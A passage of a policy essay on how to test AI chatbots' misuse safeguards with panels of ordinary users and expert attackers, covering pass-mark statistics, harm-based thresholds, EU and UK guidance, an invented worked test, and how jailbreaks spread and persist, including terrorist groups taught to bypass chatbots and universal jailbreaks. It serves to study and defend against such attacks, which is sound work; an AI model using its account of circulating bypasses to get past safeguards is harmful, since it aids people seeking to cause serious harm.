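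Testing in stages barely changes these probabilities. A single panel of 200 children, with a limit of 40 openings, would also pass a package that 20% of children can open about 54% of the time. But the sequential test uses fewer children, an average of 157 for that package and 71 for one that 10% can open.

The adult test uses just one panel of 100 older adults. Companies complained to CPSC that a package would need a success rate of 95% to meet the 90% pass mark consistently, and they were right. A package that 95% of older adults can use passes about 99% of the time, one that 90% can use passes only 58% of the time, and one that 85% can use still passes about 10% of the time.

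### How many people an AI test needs

The same method works for AI, and the simplest case is a panel in which nobody gets past the safeguard. If the true failure rate per user is $p$, the probability that all $n$ participants fail to get past is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability is only 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With no successes among 50 people, the upper limit is about 5.8%. With 200 people it is 1.5%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. So if none of 50 testers got past a safeguard, the developer still hasn't ruled out that one user in 20 would.

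Packaging testers pass a product if the observed rate is within the pass mark, so a product whose true rate is exactly at the mark passes about half the time. A stricter tester would require the upper confidence limit to be within the mark, so that the developer has to show that the product is good enough. The stricter rule makes more sense when a wrong pass could seriously hurt someone, but it requires many more participants.

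Suppose the mark is 1%, and a product exactly at the mark should have at most a 5% chance of passing. Here are three possible panels:

| Participants | Most successes allowed | Passes if the true rate is 1% | Passes if it is 0.5% | Passes if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3% | 44% | Over 99% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 3% | 92% | Over 99% |

All three panels protect the public about equally well, but with the smallest, a product with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would fail the test almost four times out of five. A developer who expects a failure rate close to the limit should pay for a larger panel.

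Testers also need a rule about repeat tests. Under the packaging table, a product with a 25% failure rate has a 6% chance of passing a single test, but a 28% chance of passing at least one of five separate tests. A developer that could discard its failed tests would probably get a pass eventually, so it should register each test before the test starts and report all the results.

### Repeated attempts and shared methods

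A 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 39% chance of at least one success over 50 independent attempts. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeed about half the time when given ten tries. If those tries were independent, the success rate for each would be about 7%.

However, the 39% figure assumes that everyone has the same chance on every attempt. If one person in 100 knows a trick that always works and nobody else ever succeeds, the failure rate per user is still 1% after 50 attempts each. Testers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per user from the attack success rate, and they have to specify the session length in the pass mark.

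Participants who know the same tricks cause a different problem, because their results are not independent. If 20 students at one college have all seen the same video, testing the twentieth tells the tester little that the first 19 did not. A standard formula gives the effective number of participants:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of people from each site, and $\rho$ measures how similar their results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different sites) to 1 (identical).

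Suppose a tester recruits 200 people, 20 from each of ten colleges, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The effective number is $200/(1+19\times0.2)$, or about 42. If nobody gets past the safeguard, the upper limit is about 7%, rather than the 1.5% it would be for 200 independent participants. If everyone at each college knew the same tricks, the effective number would be ten.

Recruiting two people from each of 100 sites would raise the effective number to about 167. This is another reason to limit how many participants come from one place, as the packaging rules do. The tester should estimate $\rho$ in a pilot study, because it can't be estimated from a panel in which nobody succeeds.

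### Working back from harm

A tester can choose a pass mark by deciding how much harm is acceptable. The expected harm in a week is

$$H = N \times s \times f \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of users, $s$ is the share who try to get the harmful help, $f$ is the failure rate per user, and $h$ is the average harm per success.

Take a chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users, and suppose that one in 100,000 tries to get help with a serious crime in a given week. That share is invented. It would mean 12,000 people trying. If the failure rate is 20%, as the packaging test allows, 2,400 of them succeed each week. If it is 0.1%, 12 succeed. Rearranging the formula gives the highest acceptable failure rate:

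$$f_{\max} = \frac{H_{\max}}{N \times s \times h}.$$

A developer could use its own records to estimate the share of users who try to get help with a crime. Suppose its filters flag 30,000 users in a week. Reviewers check a random 1,000 of them and find that 200 were seeking such help, which suggests about 6,000 among all those flagged. The developer then runs the filters on the transcripts of a human panel and finds that they flag only half of the participants, so the true number is probably nearer 12,000, or one in 100,000 users.

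The last step is the weakest, because people with something to hide may disguise their requests better than the panel did. A survey would be worse, because if one person in 1,000 ticked the wrong box, the false answers would outnumber the true ones by 100 to one.

Harm per success is even harder to estimate. It should include only the extra harm the AI makes possible, since some people would have found the same information elsewhere. Most people who get the information will probably never use it.

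The calculation is therefore good enough to choose between 20%, 1% and 0.1%, but not between 1% and 2%. If the true share who try is one in 10,000, the expected harm is ten times as high. Two products with the same failure rate may also need different marks, because a chatbot with a million users exposes far fewer people than one with a billion.

### Other ways to fix the mark

If nobody can agree on an acceptable level of harm, a standards body could choose an absolute rate. The rate would be easy to understand and the same for every developer, but the body would find it hard to justify choosing, say, 5% rather than 3%.

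Another option is to require a new product to be at least as good as the best current ones, much as AILuminate grades chatbots against a reference system. Nobody has to estimate harm, and the standard rises as products improve. But if every current product is weak, a weak new one will pass. Comparisons also need more people, because both results are uncertain. If the new and reference chatbots both have a true failure rate of 10%, a tester would need about 450 people per chatbot to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one is less than five percentage points worse.

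FAR.AI's method could be used to set the pass mark in dollars, for example by requiring that a jailbreak cost at least $10,000 to find. This suits tests with expert attackers, who may have a budget, but works poorly for tests with ordinary users, who can copy an expensive jailbreak for free once somebody posts it.

The most thorough option is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* has a developer argue that an AI assistant adds less than a fixed amount of risk, which the paper calls $T$. The developer first estimates the risk from one kind of attack as

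$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\,dt.$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts a year and $D$ is the damage from a successful one. The function $f_T(t)$ describes how long attackers keep trying, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success for someone who spends time $t$. The developer calculates this risk first without an AI assistant and then with the safeguarded one. The difference is the risk the assistant adds.

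In this model, the safeguards reduce risk by slowing people down. Suppose a novice could get all the necessary answers in 20 days without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days. If half of would-be attackers would keep trying for 20 days but only one in ten would keep trying for 60, the safeguards stop four fifths of those who would otherwise have got the answers. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why a developer needs to know how long people would keep trying.

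In the paper, the developer also keeps testing after release and promises to correct the system within a month if the risk is on course to exceed $T$. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards, and the risk takes three months to reach $T$, so a month is fast enough. The paper calls the one-month period arbitrary and leaves harms that happen faster for future work. It also says the argument is difficult to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

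The weakness of this approach is that experts have to estimate most of the inputs, including how many people will try and for how long. The paper acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false, such as the assumption that each attempt is independent, which fails when attackers share a jailbreak. However, it argues that developers can make all the assumptions cautious.

Human panels could replace some of the guesswork by showing how quickly people give up and by testing the safety case's claim that its red team is more capable than typical novices. They would still provide little evidence about somebody willing to try for months.

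A safety case is worth the effort for weapons, where one success could be disastrous. But the paper counts only people who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, so it leaves out a teenager who spends an evening trying to make fake nude images of a classmate. A fixed failure rate is more practical for that kind of harm.

### Stricter marks for worse harms

A single pass mark would be too strict for insulting poems or too lenient for computer viruses. Anthropic has published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that could help testers vary the mark. It rates jailbreaks as None, Low, Medium, High or Critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

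The rating combines scores on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can find or obtain it |

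A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, its total score sets a minimum rating. Reviewers can raise this rating, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

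The scale rates individual jailbreaks rather than products, and it doesn't include a pass mark. Testers could adapt it by rating the most harmful help that a participant might get. They should use only the capability gain and breadth axes, because the other two cover how easily people find a bypass and make it work, which a panel already measures.

Suppose each level is five times as serious as the one below, and the mark for the lowest harmful level is 20%. Dividing by five each time gives these invented marks:

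| Severity of the help | Highest acceptable failure rate | Fewest participants needed if nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 14 |
| Medium | 4% | 74 |
| High | 0.8% | 373 |
| Critical | 0.16% | 1,871 |

Panels quickly become expensive as the harm gets more severe. Even the strictest pass mark may not be strict enough, because if 12,000 people try each week, a success rate of 0.16% still means about 19 successes a week.

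Anthropic's scale covers only hacking. Testers would need a different one for self-harm or harassment, where the damage doesn't depend on giving an attacker better tools.

### What British and European guidance requires

The British government's guidance on testing safeguards doesn't set a pass mark. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. The developer:

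1. states what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the people they must stop;
2. describes the safeguards it plans to use;
3. gathers evidence that they work, partly from outside testers;
4. plans regular reassessments;
5. decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explains why.

A panel test would fit well into this process. The first step is the natural place to define the panel and the pass mark, and the results would be part of the evidence in the third step. But the guidance is voluntary, and the developer makes the final decision.

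The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code requires companies that sign it to:

- define measurable levels of risk, and justify how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable;
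- add a safety margin that allows for safeguards being bypassed;
- use safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking;
- test how well the safeguards work, and consider how likely this is to change;
- release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

The code calls for scientifically rigorous tests and lists large enough samples and statistical power (the chance that a test will detect a real effect) among the ways to show rigor. By this standard, a panel of 50 with no successes would be weak evidence for a claimed failure rate below 1%. The code doesn't set a maximum failure rate or require tests with ordinary users, although it mentions studies of how much AI helps people as one possible method.

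CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that AI companies choose how much risk to accept, but must decide in advance so that they can't relax the criteria just before a release. Packaging companies can't choose their own pass marks, because the same ones apply to everyone.

A company can also avoid some of the code's requirements by showing that a new model is about as safe as an approved one. The new model must be no more capable on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference in its safeguards that would noticeably increase the risk. The company doesn't have to compare failure rates, so it could miss a weakness that a new panel would find.

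Some researchers think the code leaves companies too much freedom. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological risk tests are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that companies make important decisions about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as decisions. This is slightly too strong for companies that have signed the code, because they must justify their criteria and record key decisions in case the EU's AI Office asks for them, though the public may never see those records.

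The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent companies its first formal questions three weeks later. Martino Lena notes that the Office can also run its own evaluations. It could test several companies' models with the same kind of panel and the same pass marks, which would make the results much easier to compare.

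### An invented test from start to verdict

Suppose a company wants to release chatbot H, and a tester needs to know whether it would help people poison someone with household products. The company, the chatbot and all the numbers are invented, and the procedure applies the packaging rules.

The tester starts by estimating the harm without safeguards. The company's records suggest that 40,000 people a year will ask for this kind of help, and experts estimate that one in 2,000 people who get it will seriously injure someone. That would mean 20 serious injuries a year. The tester sets a limit of one a year in normal conditions and two if a bypass is circulating online. The failure rate must therefore be below 5% when participants aren't shown a bypass and below 10% when they are.

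The tester recruits 1,000 adults with no training in chemistry who use chatbots every week and don't give up easily. Each works alone for an hour, trying to get a protected recipe for a harmless dye. After 30 minutes, the tester shows a random half of them a known bypass.

A pilot suggested that shared tricks would reduce the effective size of each group from 500 to 400. With 400 independent people, the upper limit stays below 5% if at most 12 (3%) succeed, and below 10% if at most 29 (7.25%) succeed. Applying the same percentages to 500 people gives cut-offs of 15 and 36. The tester publishes both cut-offs before the first session.

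Participants who fail to get the recipe then try to get full instructions for building a birdhouse. The tester replaces 60 people who can't get those either. Two judges read the transcripts without knowing who saw the demonstration, and a third settles seven disagreements.

| | Participants | Got a harmful dose | Most allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 500 | 11 (2.2%) | 15 | Pass |
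| Demonstration | 500 | 40 (8%) | 36 | Fail |

For the ease-of-use half of the test, the tester recruits 100 people from each of four groups who have good reasons to ask about poisons. Participants have 20 minutes to complete one task and five minutes to complete a similar one. The chatbot passes if at least 90% of all participants and at least 80% of each group complete both tasks. These pass marks apply to the observed rates, because wrongly passing a slightly annoying chatbot does less harm than wrongly passing a dangerous one.

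| | Completed both tasks |
|---|---|
| Nurses | 88 of 100 |
| Chemistry teachers | 91 of 100 |
| Novelists | 95 of 100 |
| People writing in a second language | 90 of 100 |
| Total | 364 of 400 (91%) |

Chatbot H passes the ease-of-use half of the test but fails overall, because too many people got the recipe after the demonstration. The company objects that the observed rate of 8% is below the 10% mark. The tester replies that, with an effective sample of 400, the true rate could be as high as 10.6%. The packaging rule compares only the observed rate with the mark, so the chatbot would have passed under that rule.

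The company must strengthen the safeguard and test the new version with new people, not just rerun the same test in the hope of a better result. It must also repeat the ease-of-use half, which chatbot H would have failed if five more people had been unable to finish their work.

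## When expert attackers must also be used

For some kinds of harm, a test with ordinary users is not enough to decide whether an AI product is safe to release. A user who finds a way around a safeguard can share it online with thousands of others, which a toddler who works out how to open a pill bottle can't do. People who misuse AI can also do far more damage than a child with a pill bottle, and they can return with a new account.

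### How bypasses spread

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get a chatbot's help with a crime. With chatbot J, each person has a 1% chance of success whatever the others do, so about ten succeed every year. Chatbot K normally stops everyone, but each year there is a 1% chance that an expert publishes a bypass and all 1,000 people copy it. Both chatbots let through an average of ten people a year. A panel of 1,000 would find about ten failures in chatbot J and almost certainly none in chatbot K. A larger panel wouldn't help, because nobody on it would know a bypass that no expert has found yet.

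A few people seem to do much of the work of developing real bypasses. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days. One Reddit forum for sharing jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in six months. Five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on the ChatGPT models of that period.

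Most shared prompts are much weaker. For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered 198 of them from online communities and tested 71 altered versions of each on nine commercial models. Only 2% of attempts produced harmful content, ranging from 0.6% to 4.1% across models, and prompts that worked on one model often failed on others. But the 2% figure averages effective prompts with ineffective ones, and someone copying from a forum would probably choose a prompt that other users recommend.

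People also teach each other to bypass safeguards in person. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They told her that Islamic State trainers had taught commanders how to get past chatbots' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, one former member recalls the trainers gathering "the top people in a room" and using a projector. The commanders could copy the bypasses they were shown without being good at finding them.

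Nobody seems to have measured how long a method usually takes to get from its inventor to ordinary users. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but their published results cover only one point in time. Methods can spread quickly. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) describes a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that went viral within three days of the model's release.

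### How long a bypass keeps working

The oldest of the five jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues found most effective had been online for over 240 days. A November 2023 update to ChatGPT cut the success rate to below 10% for about 71% of the prompts they tested. Small edits to the most effective prompts then raised their success rate from 48% to as much as 86%, so the update had blocked particular wordings better than the ideas behind them.

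Newer models resist old jailbreaks better. 0DIN, the bug-bounty company that published Hall's article, tries its catalogue of known jailbreaks on each new model. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN had finished. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue, so we can't tell what share of the jailbreaks still worked.

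Developers can respond quickly under pressure. Anthropic announced its filter against the Amazon researchers' technique 18 days after the US government restricted Fable 5. But it may be hard to confirm that a fix works. The AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in its test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final version because of a configuration problem, The Decoder reports.

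Other warnings may never reach the right person. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, he got only an automated reply. Outsiders have no way to check whether xAI fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house that would pass reports to every affected company and publish how long each takes to fix a jailbreak. Testers could also use those times to help decide when a panel result should expire.

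The time a fix takes can matter as much as the strength of the original safeguard. Let $f_0$ be the failure rate when people don't know a bypass, $f_1$ the rate when they do, and $q$ the share of the year that a working bypass is in circulation. The average failure rate over the year is

$$\bar f = (1-q)\,f_0 + q\,f_1.$$

In the invented results for chatbot D, 7% of participants succeeded without the demonstration and 41% with it. If one bypass circulates for 18 days in a year, the average success rate for the year is about 9%, and if it circulates for 240 days, the average is about 29%. Both figures are probably too high, because they are calculated as if everyone who tries has heard of the bypass.

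The demonstration half of the test gives $f_1$, the best reply to the objection that one expert can help everyone. The demonstration works only for known methods, but they don't have to be public. Testers could let experts attack the product first, then give the experts' best method to a panel and count how many can use it on a harmless target. The count could also help reviewers score ease of weaponization on Anthropic's draft severity scale, since that score assumes the attacker already has the jailbreak.

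Showing an unpublished bypass to hundreds of people is risky, so the developer should have a fix ready first, and the test software should keep its text hidden. A panel also can't test a bypass that nobody has found, so experts have to keep looking for new ones before and after release.

### Rare harms that an average hides

A child who opens a medicine bottle mostly endangers himself, so ten openings do roughly ten times as much harm as one. The harm from AI misuse can vary much more from person to person. Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot for help with a weapon that could kill thousands. Ten of them have the skill and determination to build it, and the other 9,990 are curious, angry or fantasising. The chatbot's safeguard stops 99.9% of the 9,990 but only half of the ten.

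About 15 people get through, a failure rate of 0.15%. This would meet the strictest of the invented pass marks, 0.16%, but five people who could build the weapon now have help with it. A panel of ordinary users would include nobody like them, so its failure rate would probably be even lower.

Stricter pass marks work well when each success does limited damage. They can't solve this problem, because the failure rate of the 9,990 is such weak evidence about the ten. For mass-casualty weapons, a panel's results can therefore justify stopping a release but not approving one. The developer doesn't need an expert to confirm that a safeguard is too weak if an untrained person gets past it in an hour, but still needs experts to try one that 3,000 people have failed to get past.

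Expert tests have a similar limit. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but not that it is safe. OpenAI says it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on advanced chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. FAR.AI's automated search found none for the Sol version. Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

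A rule that experts must find nothing would probably block every release. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and thinks that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks. A workable expert test therefore needs to set how much effort the safeguards must withstand. It could require, for example, that a team of ten skilled attackers find no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in 1,000 hours of work. Those numbers are invented, and choosing real ones would be at least as hard as choosing a failure rate for a panel.

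### People who come back and try elsewhere

Packaging tests limit what children can learn from one package to the next, but people who misuse AI can keep learning. The Tumbler Ridge suspect opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her first. Juelich's interviewees said Boko Haram used six chatbots and set up dedicated AI units. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich wants developers to test their safeguards against groups that share methods and return with new accounts.

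The interviews can't show how often the safeguards stopped these men, or how much the chatbots improved their attacks. Juelich also found that the group's use of AI remained conventional, although some members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. But nobody could reproduce an organisation like this by recruiting members of the public for an hour.

Switching products is easier than organising a training course. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker who gets a refusal from one model will probably try several others, so that everyone's safety depends heavily on the weakest model within reach. Suppose three chatbots have failure rates of 2%, 5% and 20%, and somebody tries each in turn. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one success is

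$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.80 \approx 25.5\%.$$

If the developer of the best chatbot cuts its failure rate tenfold, to 0.2%, the total falls only to about 24.2%. Halving the worst chatbot's failure rate would reduce the total to about 16%.

Each product should have to meet the pass mark by itself, even if an attacker it stops would go elsewhere. A developer could argue that stopping the attacker is then not worth the effort, and the argument has some merit. Anthropic used a version of it when it pointed out that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. But if every company compares itself with its weakest competitor, none has a reason to improve. Zhang also warns that such comparisons are easy to get wrong, because people rarely agree on what was already available. A regulator that wants to reduce the total harm should start with the weakest products.

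Help from another AI system could let ordinary users do some of what experts can do. Access to ChatGPT made no clear difference in *Don't Listen To Me*, but today's models are far more capable. FAR.AI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks and estimates that the cheapest one it found, for hacking with Grok 4.5, would cost an attacker $24. A person with no skill at prompting might get a similar result by asking an AI agent to find a jailbreak. No published study seems to have tested this with a panel of novices.

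Testers can capture some of this persistence by inviting a random part of the panel back. Suppose 5% succeed in the first session, 3% of the rest succeed in a second session a week later, and 2% of those still left succeed in a third. The failure rate after three sessions is $1 - 0.95 \times 0.97 \times 0.98$, or about 9.7%, nearly twice the rate after one. Between sessions, participants could look for advice online and ask other AI systems for help. Testers could also put some of them in teams of four who share everything they learn. Developers still need an expert test for attackers who would keep trying for months or who have professional training.

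### An excuse for weak security

A company could advertise that its chatbot had passed a safety test with 1,000 members of the public, and leave out that an expert got past its safeguards in ten minutes. This is a realistic worry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes AI companies' safety frameworks as having "weak teeth" and reports that some lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. A panel test would supply a number, and a flattering one for a product like chatbot A in the first example. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers like to boast when their models withstand outside attackers, and that they judge for themselves how serious a reported jailbreak is.

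Relying only on experts also has a drawback, because companies neglect what they don't test. Nearly all the published safety policies that Zhang discusses set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by transferring people from other teams. The company had good reasons to do this and doesn't say what work they left, but they couldn't do both jobs. Its cybersecurity filters don't cover fraud and scams that involve no hacking, although Anthropic has separate filters for some of the harms that the cybersecurity filters exclude.

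Academic research may be similarly lopsided. Wang and colleagues argue that red-teaming papers as a whole concentrate on the wrong problems. They want testers to attack finished products as real attackers would, and some red-team members to behave like harmless users. They also cite a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested a model without considering how people would use it.

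Neglect of common harms is probably the bigger problem today, since no company appears to use panel results to excuse anything yet. That could change quickly if passing a panel test became useful for marketing. The simplest protection is to publish panel and expert-attack results side by side for each kind of harm, without averaging them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is a partial precedent, with separate sections for challenging and representative prompts.

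### Which test should decide a release

The table below is a proposal that applies these arguments to five kinds of harm. No existing standard divides the work this way. A product that fails the deciding test shouldn't go on sale. The other test helps the developer find weaknesses and plan its monitoring.

| Harm | Test that decides release | Test that informs it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm advice to teenagers | Clinicians judge long conversations with simulated teenagers and adult stand-ins | Expert attackers | The user is the person at risk and may not be trying to get past anything |
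| Sexual images made without consent | Panel of ordinary users, including the demonstration | Expert attackers, who supply new bypasses for the demonstration | The people who make them often have no special skill, and one image is enough to do harm |
| Fraud | Panel of ordinary users, with repeat sessions | Expert attackers, who try to automate scams | Attempts are common and each loss is usually limited, but fraudsters persist |
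| Cyberattack | Expert attackers | Panel of ordinary users | One skilled person can attack many targets and reuse the same jailbreak |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Expert attackers | Panel of ordinary users, whose failures can stop a release but whose success can't approve one | A single success could kill thousands |

The self-harm row has no panel in the strict sense, because recruiting teenagers in distress would be wrong. Developers already run similar tests, such as the mental-health tests with simulated users in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). An expert attacker could still help, for example by checking whether a teenager can turn off a safety setting. But a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find matters little to a lonely 14-year-old who never looks for one.

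Testers can't ask anyone to make sexual images of real people, so the panel for that row needs a harmless stand-in, as the weapons panels do. Adult volunteers could supply photographs of themselves, and the developer could tell the system never to make pictures of them as clowns. Participants would then try to get such a picture. As with the dye recipe, testers would have to check that the clown rule is about as hard to get around as the real one.

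Fraud is the hardest category to assign to one kind of test. A panel test suits the case of a person writing one fake bank message, but an AI agent that contacts 50,000 people a day can do damage on a scale closer to a cyberattack. If experts can get a product to run such a campaign by itself, the release decision should depend on the expert test as well as the panel test. Conversely, a minor hacking request, such as how to get into a sibling's games account, belongs in the panel test.

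A developer can still release a product that fails an expert test in one subject. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. A developer whose chatbot fails only the expert test for biological weapons could do the same, as long as experts then test the restricted version and legitimate biologists take part in the ease-of-use test.

Developers don't have this option with open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. After release, the developer can't ban users, add a filter or fix a bypass, and a skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the altered model. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A panel that tested only the original version would have missed this risk. For open-weight models, experts should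 decide the image row too, and their test should include attempts to alter the model itself.
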